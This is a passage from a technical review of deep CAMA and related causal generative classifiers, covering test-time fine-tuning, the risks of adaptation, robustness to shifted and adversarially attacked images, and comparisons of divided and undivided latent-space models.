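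In Puli and colleagues' main example, the label y and the nuisance n are numbers, and the input has two features, y − n and y + n, each with added noise. A predictor that weights the features separately can fail when the relationship between n and y changes, even if its weights were fit to randomised data. Adding the features together cancels n and leaves 2y plus noise. A predictor based on this sum never does worse, on average, than one that ignores the input. They prove that the same guarantee holds for any representation if, under the randomised distribution, n adds no information about the label once the representation is known.

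The single pixel does not meet this condition, since learning m changes the probability of A from 0.32 to 0.11 or 0.44. If nearly all of A's inputs had m = 1 and nearly all of B's had m = 0, a predictor that does not observe m and assumes it is independent of the class would have an average log-probability of about −0.75 for the correct class. This is worse than the −0.69 it would get by always giving each class a probability of 50%.

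The condition holds for a digit whose position is visible in the image, because being told the position adds no information, but it fails for a rotated 6 that could be a 9. An independent prior is therefore best suited to nuisance factors that the image reveals.

It may also be possible to reduce reliance on such correlations without separating the nuisance factor. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) argue in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* that class-conditional generative models can do this because they have to model all the features of an input, not mainly those spuriously correlated with the label.

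### The dispute over causal notation

The meta-reviewer of the paper by Zhang and colleagues recommended acceptance but called its causal aspect "somewhat decorative", adding that one could essentially remove all the causal notions. In deep CAMA's graph, intervening on M and conditioning on it coincide:

p(x,y|do(m=0)) = p(x,y|m=0) = p(y) ∫ p(x|y,z,m=0) p(z) dz.

The notation would make a difference if Y influenced M. In the pixel example with correlated training data, the probability of A for a black pixel is 0.76 when conditioning on m = 1 and 0.44 when intervening to set m = 1. But Zhang and colleagues set aside graphs where Y influences M when they built the model.

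The meta-reviewer also complained that the model involves no true intervention or counterfactual, such as what an image would have looked like if nobody had moved the digit. Redrawing shifted digits with m = 0 comes close, but the classifier does not use the redrawn images.

Zhang and colleagues replied in the rebuttal that calling the model a conditional VAE was a misunderstanding. They argued that their causal view defines valid manipulations, provides a way to build models for general causal graphs, and gives a reason to fine-tune some networks and not others. The reviewer who had questioned the notation was not persuaded and kept the original score.

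The definition of valid manipulations is useful only if we can tell, independently of the model, which real actions count as interventions on M. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) warns against the circularity of letting a model's own notion of intervention determine which actions count. Every causal model that fits the observational data would then automatically be correct about interventions, and no experiment could refute it. Zhang and colleagues' tests with moved digits avoid this circularity because the experimenters specify the shift in pixels without consulting the model. Their inconsistent treatment of gradient-based attacks comes closer to being circular.

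Causal reasoning is most justified for tables of measurements, where the designer has to sort the columns into causes and effects. In the infection example, the causal graph adds the assumption that infection and the fever drug will affect temperature in the same way at the next hospital. Zhang and colleagues could have stated such an assumption without the do-notation, but nobody can infer it from the first hospital's data.

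## Adapting the nuisance part to unlabelled test inputs

Selective updating makes the most direct use of the division between M and Z. When test images contain a manipulation absent from training, deep CAMA can train only M's networks on those unlabelled images before classifying them. Zhang and colleagues propose this fine-tuning because no training set can cover every manipulation.

### A bound for images without labels

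For a labelled image, training raises ELBO(x,y). An unlabelled image has no y, so fine-tuning aims to raise log p(x), the log-probability of the image whatever its class. Each class c has its own bound:

log p(x, y=c) ≥ ELBO(x,c).

Exponentiating both sides preserves the inequality, and summing over the classes turns the left side into p(x). Taking the logarithm again gives

log p(x) ≥ log Σ exp[ ELBO(x,c) ] = ELBO(x).

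Suppose that 7 and 1 are the only plausible classes for an image, with ELBOs of −100 and −103. Then ELBO(x) is about −99.95. Its gradient is an average of the gradients for the separate classes, weighted by a softmax of their ELBOs. Here 95% of the weight goes to 7, so fine-tuning mainly changes M's networks to make the image more probable as a 7. If the shift had reversed the two scores, fine-tuning would mainly make the image more probable as a 1. Fine-tuning therefore depends on the class scores already being right for most images.

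Most test-time adaptation methods start from a discriminative classifier and minimise entropy, the uncertainty in its class probabilities, as Corrales and Ríos Insua (2026) explain in *A probabilistic framework for online test-time adaptation*. Entropy falls whenever the classifier becomes more confident, even if no class explains the image any better. In the example, lowering the ELBO for 1 from −103 to −110 would remove almost all the entropy but also lower ELBO(x) slightly, to −100. Corrales and Ríos Insua note that a proper Bayesian update would use the likelihood of the test inputs, which requires a generative model of each class. Deep CAMA has such a model, although it follows the gradient of a bound instead of computing a full Bayesian update. It must compute ten ELBOs for each unlabelled digit, but only one for each labelled digit.

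### Which networks change

Fine-tuning maximises a mixture of two averages, with a weight α between 0 and 1:

α × (average of ELBO(x,y) over labelled training images) + (1 − α) × (average of ELBO(x) over unlabelled test images).

The first average discourages changes that would harm the model on its original data, so whoever deploys the model must keep some labelled training images. In some experiments, Zhang and colleagues replaced ELBO(x,y) with the bound for clean images, which sets m = 0. This protects less of the model because it keeps M's branch of the decoder accurate at m = 0 but doesn't train M's encoder to produce a value near zero for a clean image.

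Fine-tuning updates only two networks:

- *M's branch of the decoder*, which has to learn how the new manipulation changes an image.
- *The encoder for M*, because the encoder for Z takes m as an input, and a poor value of m leads to poor values of z.

The decoder branches for Y and Z, the merging network, and the encoder for Z stay frozen. Judging by the layer sizes in the MNIST version, the two updated networks contain about a third of the model's parameters.

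If fine-tuning could change every network, the model might fit a shifted 7 by altering what a 1 looks like. Freezing the class branch prevents this. Zhang and colleagues justify the choice by modularity. *Test-Time Adaptation by Causal Trimming* (2025) similarly assumes, for discriminative classifiers, that only the distribution of non-causal factors changes at test time.

Other methods adapt the class model itself. *Backpropagation-Free Test-Time Adaptation via Probabilistic Gaussian Alignment* (2025) represents each class as a Gaussian distribution over image features and estimates its parameters from test images. According to the paper, doing this naively on a stream of images biases the likelihoods, because there are few samples, and makes early predictions overconfident. Deep CAMA does not re-estimate the classes, but its nuisance networks still learn from the model's own class scores.

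Freezing the other networks doesn't restrict M to nuisance factors. M could also encode the shape of the digit, and if that improved the reconstruction of the 784 pixels, the gain would outweigh the increase in the KL term. In the extreme case, M's branch would generate the entire digit, and the model would reconstruct the image equally well under every class. ELBO(x) would be high, but the class scores would be useless. The objective doesn't rule this out, but fine-tuning improved accuracy in Zhang and colleagues' tests, so it can't have happened to any great extent there.

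### How many test images it needs

By default, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned on 50% of the manipulated test images in the shift experiments and on all of them in the attack experiments. When they varied the amount, 1%, or about 100 of MNIST's 10,000 test images, was enough to learn a vertical shift. Further tests, one with a smaller branch for M and one with m = 0 for the clean images, also suggested that very little data is needed.

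These 100 digits all had the same kind of manipulation. Each image has its own m, so the digits in a batch can move by different distances, but M's networks have to learn from the batch how the manipulation works. If 100 images had 100 unrelated manipulations, the networks would have only one example of each. Zhang and colleagues leave manipulations that arrive one after another to future work.

Fine-tuning also requires test images before the model classifies them. In the attack experiments, it used the same images the model was then tested on. Corrales and Ríos Insua describe this kind of prediction as close to transductive learning, where the aim is to label particular inputs rather than to find a rule for all inputs. They argue that it can be legitimate because the inputs carry information about the new conditions and no labels leak. *GATE* (2026), a method for vision-language models,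 likewise passes over the unlabelled test images once to gather statistics before making its final predictions. Such methods suit an archive of scanned forms better than a machine that has to read each form as it arrives.

*Efficient Test-Time Adaptation through Latent Subspace Coefficients Search* (2025) doesn't need a batch. It keeps a classifier's weights fixed and searches for latent coefficients that suit a single image. Deep CAMA could similarly search for the best m for each image. That could correct a poor estimate from M's encoder, but it wouldn't help if M's branch had never learned to produce the manipulation.

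### Learning a new prior

Liu and colleagues use unlabelled test images differently. CSG-DA, the domain-adaptation version of their model, keeps the same mechanisms p(x|s,v) and p(y|s) for training and test images but learns a new prior, p̃(s,v), for the test images. It maximises

E[ log( p̃(s,v) p(x|s,v) / q̃(s,v|x) ) ],

averaged over test images, with s and v drawn from the encoder q̃(s,v|x). At the same time, it fits the labelled training images under the old prior. As in CSG-ind, reweighting the draws lets one encoder serve both priors.

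CSG-DA and deep CAMA make different assumptions about what has changed between training and test. Suppose the training digits appeared in every position but 0s were usually on the left, whereas test digits are equally likely to be anywhere. The model has already learned how position affects an image, so it only needs a new prior, which CSG-DA learns. If no training digit was on the left, the model also has to learn what such digits look like, which deep CAMA's fine-tuning addresses. In CSG-DA, however, the mechanisms appear in both objectives, which are optimised together, so the test images can influence the mechanisms as well as the prior.

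Liu and colleagues tested CSG-DA on the 0s and 1s whose position predicted their class in training. When the test digits were all centred, CSG-DA reached 97.6% accuracy, compared with 81.4% for CSG without adaptation. Domain-adversarial training, which learns features that look alike in training and test images, reached 40.9%, and three other adaptation methods scored between 40.4% and 41.9%. All four did worse than the ordinary classifier, which scored 42.9% without adaptation. Liu and colleagues think adaptation made these methods rely more on position, a misleading cue.

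The new prior may not explain the whole improvement. CSG-ind, which discards the correlation between s and v, was only 1.2 points more accurate than CSG, while CSG-DA was 16.2 points more accurate. CSG-DA's learned prior can both remove the correlation and make central positions common. But CSG-DA also trains its encoder on centred digits, which are almost absent from CSG-ind's training data, and the experiment doesn't separate these effects.

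The improvement was smaller in the other tests. On digits with random shifts around the centre, CSG-DA reached 72.0%, about 10 points more than CSG. Across 12 tests on photographs and other realistic images, CSG-DA scored 0.1 to 1.8 points higher than CSG.

### When adaptation does harm

Adaptation can make a good classifier worse, especially when the test inputs differ little from the training data. In *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026) applied three methods to photographs with 15 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity. On average, the methods raised accuracy by 12 to 13 percentage points, but each lowered it in six or seven of the 75 conditions. Most of these conditions were mild changes in brightness, fog, contrast or focus, where the original classifier was already at least 90% accurate.

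Jhawar and Wang (2026) explain this pattern with a simple model in *When is Test-Time Adaptation Identifiable From Unlabeled Evidence?* Two equally common classes have Gaussian distributions with means −μ and μ and standard deviation σ, and the classifier separates them with a threshold at zero. At test time, both distributions move by δ. The classifier can keep its threshold or move it to the average of n unlabelled test inputs. Moving it corrects for the shift but adds error, because the average is itself an estimate. For large n, moving the threshold is better only if the size of the shift exceeds approximately

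√(μ² + σ²) / √n.

With μ = 2, σ = 1 and 100 test inputs, this is about 0.22. Deep CAMA adjusts far more than one number, so it may need more than 100 images to benefit from adapting to a shift that small.

A change in class frequencies can mislead adaptation even with unlimited data. Suppose that 75% of the test inputs belong to the class with mean 2, and neither class has moved. The adaptive classifier moves its threshold to the new overall average, which is 1. The best threshold is about −0.27, because an ambiguous input is now more likely to belong to the more common class. Jhawar and Wang prove that this adjustment always goes in the wrong direction when only the class frequencies have changed. Deep CAMA could make a similar mistake, because p(y) stays fixed during fine-tuning and only M's networks can adjust to an unusual mix of digits. CSG-DA has an advantage here because it can represent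 new class frequencies with a new prior over s.

For methods that adapt continuously, even the order of the inputs matters. Jhawar and Wang compared four adaptation methods and no adaptation on pairs of sequences containing the same images, one in random order and one in a correlated order. The order changed which option was best in 157 of 270 pairs on one benchmark and 33 of 36 on another. A global summary of the images that ignores their order therefore isn't enough to choose the best option.

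Continuous adaptation can also collapse, so that the classifier assigns nearly everything to a few classes. *The Batch Size Can Be One* (2026) detects this by periodically reclassifying stored examples and measuring the share assigned to the most common class. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) undoes some of the adaptation when predictions become too concentrated, because a reset on a fixed schedule can come too early or too late. But Guha Majumdar and Saha saw no sign of collapse over 256 consecutive batches. Deep CAMA's frozen class branch and labelled training images should offer some protection, but its published experiments don't include a long stream of changing manipulations.

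### Comparing adapted and unadapted models

Deep CAMA's fine-tuned version learns from the manipulated test images, while the baselines in the published comparisons do not. One reviewer of the paper by Zhang and colleagues therefore asked them to fine-tune two baselines as well, "for more fair comparisons". These were Sohn's form of the conditional VAE and the deep variational information bottleneck, a discriminative classifier that predicts from a compressed, noisy code. The request matters because, as the reviewer noted, these baselines were very close to deep CAMA in accuracy on vertically shifted digits.

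Guha Majumdar and Saha show how much an unadapted baseline can understate how well a discriminative network can perform. One of their three methods only recalculates the averages and variances the network uses to normalise its internal features. It has no causal graph or latent variables and takes no gradient steps, yet it raised average accuracy by 12.17 points. If an adapted divided model beats an unadapted network by a similar margin, the difference could come entirely from access to the test images.

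Neither baseline models p(x), so Deep CAMA's objective can't be applied to them directly, and they would need another, such as minimising entropy. A closer comparison would use the undivided conditional VAE of Kingma and colleagues, for which ELBO(x) has the same form. Fine-tuning a similar share of its parameters on the same images would test whether reserving some networks for nuisance factors helps.

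Liu and colleagues did compare their model, CSG, with an adapted control. They removed the division between s and v, so that the whole latent vector could affect the label, and let this undivided model learn a new prior from the test images. On the randomly shifted digits, adaptation raised the undivided model's accuracy from 54.8% to 68.1%, a slightly larger gain than CSG's. CSG was still 3.9 points more accurate after adaptation, but the undivided model's results varied by ±17.4 points over ten runs, so this difference is weak evidence for the division. The experiment also doesn't test selective updating, because both models learned a new prior for all their latent variables.

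## Deep CAMA's results on shifted and attacked inputs

In 2020, Zhang and colleagues tested deep CAMA on moved digits, attacked digits, photographs of aeroplanes and frogs, and a synthetic table of measurements. They reported most results as curves, with few numbers in the text, so readers can usually tell which model did better but can only estimate by how much.

### Moved digits

The standard network in the main comparison has four fully connected hidden layers and no convolutions. Zhang and colleagues trained it and deep CAMA on clean, centred digits, then tested both on digits shifted vertically or horizontally, with shift ranges from 0 to 0.9. An MNIST image is 28 pixels across, and the digit fits in a box of 20 by 20 pixels near the middle. The shifts appear to be fractions of the image's height or width. If so, a shift of 0.5 pushes about half of the box past the edge, and a shift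 of 0.9 pushes out all of it, so no classifier could recover the digit unless the missing part reappears on the opposite side.

Before fine-tuning, deep CAMA did only slightly better than the standard network on vertical shifts. For horizontal shifts, Zhang and colleagues claim only competitive performance, and they explicitly do not claim superior robustness to unseen manipulations without fine-tuning. These results are roughly what one should expect, because the model's M branch has received only zeros at that point.

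Fine-tuning deep CAMA on unlabelled test digits with the same kind of shift clearly raised its accuracy, and fine-tuning on a mixture of vertical and horizontal shifts also helped. Zhang and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on one direction and tested it on the other. The accuracy curves with and without fine-tuning overlap, so adapting to horizontal shifts neither harmed accuracy on vertical ones nor really improved it. Their description of this result as generalisation to unseen shifts is therefore generous.

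In a second set of experiments, the training data included digits shifted in one direction, with a range of 0.5. Deep CAMA then did much better on shifts in that direction even without fine-tuning, and fine-tuning improved its results further at the larger shifts. It also kept its accuracy on shifts in the other direction. The fully connected network got worse on shifts in the direction it had not seen, as did a wider version with up to 1,024 units per layer.

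How much accuracy a standard network loses depends on its architecture and the manipulation. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with a network of four convolutional layers, training on vertical shifts clearly hurt accuracy on horizontal ones, but training on horizontal shifts had little effect on vertical ones. Adding whitened digits (whitening removes correlations between pixels) hurt accuracy on both. So discriminative networks can have the weakness that motivated deep CAMA, but it doesn't appear in every case.

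A reviewer of the paper by Zhang and colleagues guessed that a standard network trained on shifts in both directions would be robust to both, and wanted to see deep CAMA beat it, but the paper doesn't include this comparison. The guess is a good one, since the network in *MNIST-C* reached 99.07% accuracy on translated digits after training on them. Someone who knows which shifts to expect therefore has little reason to use deep CAMA for this task.

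Another reviewer suspected that the failures on shifted digits came as much from the choice of network as from the task, since a modern object detector should easily find a digit that has moved. The main comparison is open to this objection because Deep CAMA's encoders are convolutional and the network it is compared with is not. Zhang and colleagues report the convolutional network's results separately. Stronger baselines also narrowed the gap on vertical shifts.

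### Attacked digits

Zhang and colleagues again trained both models on clean digits only, then attacked them with FGSM and PGD, changing each pixel by up to 0.5 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Deep CAMA was considerably more accurate than the fully connected network under both attacks. Fine-tuning on the attacked digits raised accuracy by another 20 to 40 percentage points and left accuracy on clean digits unchanged.

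Results at the upper end of this scale are of little use for judging the classifiers, because an attacker who may change every pixel by 0.5 can turn the whole image the same grey, which erases the digit. No classifier can then do better than guess, so accuracy well above 10% at that distortion would mean the attack had failed to find the best alteration.

More seriously, part of the 20 to 40 points gained from fine-tuning could come from a mismatch between the attack and the adapted model, not from what M's networks learned about the attack. The attacker alters the images by following the gradients of the model before adaptation. Deep CAMA can adapt only once those images exist, and fine-tuning then changes M's networks, so the alterations no longer fit the model that classifies them. Checking this would require attacking the fine-tuned model afresh, or giving the attacker the whole procedure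 and letting it plan for the adaptation. Zhang and colleagues report neither test.

The gain still has value against an attacker who sends a large batch of images and can't respond to the defence. That is a realistic case, and the measured accuracy is the relevant one for it. But this attacker is much weaker than the worst-case attacker in Mądry and colleagues' definition of robustness.

### Aeroplanes and frogs

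The only photographs in the 2020 experiments come from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour images in ten classes. Zhang and colleagues used only the aeroplane and frog classes because classifiers based on VAEs classify less than 50% of clean images correctly on the full ten-class set. They trained deep CAMA on clean images and on copies with added Gaussian noise, which served as the manipulated data.

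On clean images, deep CAMA had an accuracy of 88.85%, compared with 95.60% for a convolutional network with twice as many channels and 50% for always answering "frog". Deep CAMA made about two and a half times as many errors as the convolutional network.

The order reversed under FGSM and PGD attacks, and deep CAMA was significantly more accurate than the convolutional network even before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning added 5 to 8 points in most conditions, far less than on MNIST. Zhang and colleagues concede that it failed against PGD with a distortion of 0.2, the largest they tried. They don't say whether the convolutional network, like deep CAMA, was trained on noisy images, so some of deep CAMA's advantage might come from the noise.

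They conjectured that a better generative model of photographs would make the method more robust. That may be right, but it can't be tested on a two-class task where the generative model is already the weak point.

### Measurements with a known graph

The synthetic table is an easier test for deep CAMA, because Zhang and colleagues generated the data from a causal graph and gave the model the same graph. They produced 1,000 rows and used 450 for training, 50 for validation and 500 for testing. Quadratic functions link the variables, with Gaussian noise added.

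The first test shifted the co-parents by up to 3.0 and let the children change accordingly. The standard network's accuracy dropped sharply as the shift grew, while deep CAMA's changed little, as the theory predicts. Deep CAMA was robust here because the designer sorted the columns correctly, not because the model separates M from Z.

The second test shifted the children by up to 1.0 and left everything else unchanged, as when a clinic's pain scale runs high, so M had a shift to model. Deep CAMA, trained only on clean rows, was more robust than the standard network even before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning improved it further, especially at large shifts, without hurting performance on clean rows. Downward shifts gave similar results, and so did FGSM and PGD attacks restricted to the children and co-parents.

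Deep CAMA is much larger than the standard network, which makes these comparisons harder to interpret. For the table of measurements, the layer widths imply about 3.5 million parameters for deep CAMA and about 3,100 for the standard network. Zhang and colleagues found that a larger standard network did no better on MNIST, but they don't report testing a larger one on the table of measurements.

They tested deep CAMA with wrong causal graphs in two series of experiments. In the milder series, they only mislabelled some children as co-parents, and deep CAMA kept its lead over the standard network until the mistakes became too severe. In the harder series, they swapped children with co-parents, so each mistake put two variables in the wrong place. The model was still competitive with the correctly specified version after one swap, but its robustness became significantly worse with more.

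These tests support the claim that the causal sorting matters, because the same architecture does worse with a worse graph. They also show how much the method depends on its user to supply an accurate graph. A reviewer asked whether users can detect a wrong graph after the fact, and Zhang and colleagues offer no measure for this. They recommend working closely with domain experts and carefully evaluating causal discovery algorithms. They could count the mistakes in their own experiment because they had written the graph themselves.

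### Whether low accuracy explains the robustness

The meta-reviewer of the paper by Zhang and colleagues questioned whether deep CAMA looks robust under attack only because its clean accuracy is low. If standard networks become more fragile as they become more accurate, a poor classifier would have an advantage under attack that has nothing to do with causes or latent variables. The meta-reviewer pointed to deep CAMA's accuracy of less than 50% on CIFAR-10, suspected that logistic regression would do better, and remarked that an adversary "need not do anything at all" to bring such a model below half.

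A classifier that labels every CIFAR-10 image a frog is 10% accurate on both clean and attacked images. It is useless, but it will score highly on any measure of robustness based only on the *loss* of accuracy.

The 2020 experiments only partly answer the objection that low clean accuracy explains deep CAMA's robustness. The synthetic table rules that out there, because deep CAMA matched the standard network on clean rows and was still more robust, but the model also had the correct causal graph for that data. For images, the obvious control would be to weaken a standard network until its clean accuracy on aeroplanes and frogs was also about 89%, then attack it in the same way. If it stayed as fragile as the stronger network, the objection would be much weaker. Zhang and colleagues did not run this control, and the meta-reviewer did not find MNIST convincing because it is so easy.

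The meta-reviewer also complained that the paper didn't compare deep CAMA with any existing methods for making networks robust, and named four. A comparison with an undefended network can show that a method has some effect, but not that it is a good defence. One of the more favourable reviewers thought deep CAMA was still far less robust to attacks than the best defences.

### Later tests by other groups

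Two groups have since tested deep CAMA against stronger models. Ness, Marijan and Bose (2023) wrote their own implementation for *Measuring the Effect of Causal Disentanglement on the Adversarial Robustness* and trained it with shifted images as the manipulated data. They compared it with three other models designed to separate causes of the label from accidental associations. CaaM does this with an attention mechanism. CausalAdv and DICE are also trained on attacked images, unlike deep CAMA. The three comparison models all used ResNet18, while deep CAMA kept its original, simpler design.

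Ness and colleagues tested each model with seven attacks: FGSM and several versions of PGD and of the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for a small change to the input that alters the predicted class. Each entry below gives accuracy on clean inputs, then mean accuracy over the seven attacks.

| Model | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep CAMA | 95.6%, 81.8% | 35.1%, 23.3% | 15.2%, 9.2% |
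| CaaM | 99.6%, 18.3% | 83.6%, 4.5% | 54.7%, 1.7% |
| CausalAdv | 99.3%, 97.4% | 80.5%, 45.4% | 52.4%, 23.7% |
| DICE | 99.1%, 97.0% | 79.3%, 39.7% | 52.1%, 22.3% |

The MNIST column is the best independent evidence in deep CAMA's favour. Deep CAMA was only 4 points less accurate than CaaM on clean images but more than 63 points more accurate under attack, although it hadn't trained on any attacked images. Ness and colleagues found this surprising. The 4-point gap in clean accuracy seems too small to explain the lead under attack. But CausalAdv and DICE, which did train on attacked images, beat deep CAMA on both clean and attacked digits, so training on attacks was the better defence here.

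On CIFAR-10 the meta-reviewer's objection looks strong. Deep CAMA lost 33.6% of its clean accuracy under attack, the smallest relative loss of the four models. CausalAdv lost 43.6% but classified nearly twice as many attacked images correctly. Relative loss also makes weak models look more robust than they are, because guessing gives 10% accuracy. If one counts only accuracy above that level, deep CAMA lost 47% and CausalAdv 50%, which removes most of deep CAMA's apparent advantage.

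Ness and colleagues also measured how well each model separates its two signals and found a strong correlation with robustness (r = 0.82) over the 12 combinations of model and dataset. Deep CAMA had the highest separation score, 0.917 out of 1. Its two signals were the decoder's features for the class and a sample of Z, so the score indicates that Z carries little information about the class. The score is not evidence for the division between M and Z, because M is not one of the two signals and an undivided conditional VAE could get the same score.

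The second re-test is much less favourable to deep CAMA. In the 2024 *CausalDiff* paper, Zhang, Chen and colleagues used it as a baseline on CIFAR-10 and tested it against two kinds of attack. AutoAttack combines four attacks, one of which needs no gradients, so it can succeed where a single gradient-based attack fails. They ran it with a limit of 8/255 on the change to any pixel, and again with a limit of 0.5 on the overall size of the change. StAdv bends the image slightly, moving pixels instead of altering their values.

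| Model | Clean | AutoAttack, limit per pixel | AutoAttack, overall limit | StAdv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep CAMA | 32.19% | 3.38% | 5.53% | 27.54% |
| DICE | 82.85% | 37.51% | 41.58% | 82.46% |
| Network trained on per-pixel attacks | 93.36% | 70.90% | 69.73% | 2.93% |
| CausalDiff | 90.23% | 83.01% | 86.33% | 89.84% |

Deep CAMA lost about nine-tenths of its already low accuracy under the per-pixel version of AutoAttack. This changes the dispute about clean accuracy, since the meta-reviewer had asked whether a poor classifier might be robust merely because it is poor, and deep CAMA was not robust to this attack.

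Ness and colleagues found 23.3% under attack on the same dataset, even though they allowed alterations at least as large. Their per-pixel limit was also 8/255, and their limit on overall size was 1.0, twice that of Zhang, Chen and colleagues. One likely cause of the difference is the choice of attacks. Ness and colleagues averaged over seven, including the single-step FGSM, whereas AutoAttack in effect keeps whichever of its attacks works on each image. Deep CAMA also draws m and z at random whenever it classifies, which makes its gradients noisy and can make attacks that rely on them less effective. The two implementations may differ as well. DICE scored about the same in both studies, but CausalAdv also fell, from 45.4% to 24.36% or 8.76%, depending on the version.

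If the attacks are the main reason, then the 2020 results probably overstate deep CAMA's robustness too, because they rest on FGSM and PGD alone. Failure under a standard attack proves that a classifier is vulnerable, but withstanding one shows only that the attack failed with the settings used.

Deep CAMA held up far better against StAdv, with accuracy falling from 32.19% to 27.54%. DICE lost even less without a latent variable for position, so the result is not strong evidence that M helps, even though bending an image is closer to moving a digit than changing pixel values is. The network trained on per-pixel attacks fell to 2.93%. StAdv therefore seems especially effective against networks trained that way, and deep CAMA may have done better partly because it wasn't.

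CausalDiff too divides its latent space, and was both accurate and robust by its own figures. This fits the conjecture that a stronger generative model would help, but it is weak support for dividing the latent space, because CausalDiff also replaces the VAE with a diffusion model and removes suspected adversarial noise before it classifies.

Neither group reports fine-tuning deep CAMA on the test images, so both tested a version that its designers regarded as incomplete. Neither group tested moved digits, the manipulation that deep CAMA is best suited to handle. The evidence for that case is still mainly the 2020 curves, which mainly compare deep CAMA with a fully connected network.

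## Comparisons of divided and undivided models

One reviewer of the paper by Zhang and colleagues suspected that deep CAMA did not need its divided latent space to be robust. The reviewer argued that VAEs can be good at separating factors anyway, so a plain conditional VAE might do just as well. The reviewer gave the formula for such a model, p(z)p(y)p(x|z,y), which is the undivided model of Kingma and colleagues. It generates the image from its class and a single latent group. The obvious experiment was to train this model on the same digits and give it the same tests.

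Zhang and colleagues ran a different experiment. The reviewer had cited Sohn and colleagues as a reference for conditional VAEs, but their model generates the label from the image rather than the image from the label. Zhang and colleagues added that model and the deep variational information bottleneck to their appendix. Both came close to deep CAMA on vertically shifted digits, and the reviewer called the results "very tight". Both did much worse than deep CAMA under PGD attacks.

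Both added models are discriminative, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the division. Zhang and colleagues attribute deep CAMA's lead to its being a generative classifier, especially with fine-tuning. That explanation is probably right for PGD, but it doesn't attribute the lead to the division. The reviewer had complained that the original baseline was deterministic while deep CAMA was probabilistic. The two added models are also probabilistic and still did badly under PGD, so randomness alone doesn't explain deep CAMA's robustness.

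The result on shifted digits supports deep CAMA less strongly. Deep CAMA is better suited to shifts than to any other manipulation, but two models that neither generate images nor reserve latent variables for position performed almost as well.

### Deep CAMA with an untrained M

Some of deep CAMA's results may already include the missing test of an undivided model. When Zhang and colleagues train on clean digits only, they fix m = 0 throughout, so the decoder learns p(x|y,z,m=0). This is an ordinary conditional VAE with 64 latent dimensions and one constant input. If they also keep m = 0 when classifying, the curve labelled deep CAMA without fine-tuning shows the results of an undivided model.

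Their prediction formula draws m from the encoder q(m|x) instead, and they state no exception for models trained on clean data. But that encoder is still untrained at this point. With ordinary small starting weights, it would return a mean near 0 and a standard deviation near 1 for every image, so m would be close to pure noise. The decoder's first layer for M would be untrained too, because the gradient for each of its weights is proportional to an input that was always zero. Passing noise through random weights should make the decoder draw worse digits. Since the model still did slightly better than the standard network on vertical shifts, m = 0 seems more likely, but this is a guess. In their NeurIPS rebuttal, Zhang and colleagues promised to publish the code, which would show which setting they used.

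Whichever value they used, M's networks had learned nothing about manipulations. This matters most for the attacks on MNIST, where Deep CAMA was considerably more accurate than the fully connected network under FGSM and PGD before any fine-tuning, although only one of its latent groups had been trained. That degree of robustness to those two attacks therefore did not require a trained division. In the experiment on aeroplanes and frogs, M may have contributed something, because its networks had been trained on noisy copies of the photographs.

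That leaves fine-tuning as the division's main contribution on clean-trained MNIST models. Zhang and colleagues report no comparison with a fine-tuned undivided generative model.

### Rotations absent from training

Other researchers have built undivided versions of their own models, but their results don't transfer directly to deep CAMA because the division affects classification differently. Deep CAMA compares how well each class explains an image, and joining Z and M leaves those comparisons unchanged if the model applies Bayes' rule exactly. DIVA, CSG and CausalDiff predict the class from only one group of latent variables, so merging the groups gives the classifier access to information that the division had excluded.

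Ilse and colleagues tested DIVA on rotated digits. They took 100 training digits from each MNIST class and rotated copies of all 1,000 by 15, 30, 45, 60 and 75 degrees. Counting the originals at 0 degrees, this gave six angles. They trained on five, tested on the sixth, and repeated each test ten times. For the undivided control, they replaced DIVA's three latent groups with one, gave it a standard Gaussian prior, and fed it to both auxiliary classifiers.

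| Test angle | Undivided VAE | DIVA |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 88.4% | 93.5% |
| 15° | 98.3% | 99.3% |
| 30° | 97.4% | 99.1% |
| 45° | 97.4% | 99.2% |
| 60° | 97.9% | 99.3% |
| 75° | 84.0% | 93.0% |
| Average | 93.9% | 97.2% |

DIVA did better at every angle. About 70% of the total gain comes from 0° and 75°, where the model has to extrapolate beyond the angles it trained on. But errors fell by about two thirds at the middle angles, compared with about half at the two ends.

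The control is at a disadvantage, however, because its digit classifier reads the same vector as the auxiliary classifier that predicts the rotation angle. The auxiliary classifier has a weight of 2,000 in DIVA's objective, so training encourages the control to encode the angle where it can harm digit classification. At 75°, the coordinates that encode the angle may take values that did not occur when the digit classifier was trained. In DIVA, the angle has its own group of coordinates, which the digit classifier does not use.

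To make an undivided model robust, a designer would drop the angle classifier or train the model against it. Domain-adversarial training, which takes the second approach, averaged 94.3% on the same test. Three other methods without DIVA's latent groups averaged between 95.2% and 95.8%. All four beat the undivided VAE, which suggests that it was a weak control. DIVA beat the best of the four by 1.4 points, less than half its lead over the undivided VAE.

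The control also lacks DIVA's learned priors, which depend on the domain and the class. Removing them is reasonable because they help make the division work, but it means we can't tell from the experiment how much of the gain comes from them.

Another limitation is that the test images are rotated copies of the training digits. This is true for both models, so it doesn't bias the comparison, but the test measures only whether a model recognises digits it was trained on at a new angle. A deployed classifier usually has to handle digits it wasn't trained on as well.

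In a separate experiment, Ilse and colleagues removed the 60° digits from DIVA's training set and tested it at 75° again. Its accuracy fell from 93.0% to 73.8%, a loss of about 19 points, compared with 9 points from removing the division. Removing the 30° digits instead left accuracy at 93.1%. The nearest training angle therefore mattered about twice as much as the structure of the latent space. Adding the 60° digits back without their class labels raised accuracy to 80.6%, recovering about a third of the loss.

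On the malaria images, Ilse and colleagues compared DIVA with a discriminative network that has the same architecture at test time. They report no results for an undivided VAE. They measured the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a model ranks a random infected cell above a random uninfected one. Averaged over ten held-out patients, it was 95.8% for DIVA and 95.2% for the network, an improvement they note is within the standard error.

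In two of the patients, the stain turned the cells pink, much like the parasite. Dividing the latent space should help most in cases like these, where the nuisance factor looks like evidence for the class. DIVA did better than the network for one patient (93.3% against 90.6%) but not for the other (82.1% against 82.8%).

### Digits whose position predicts their class

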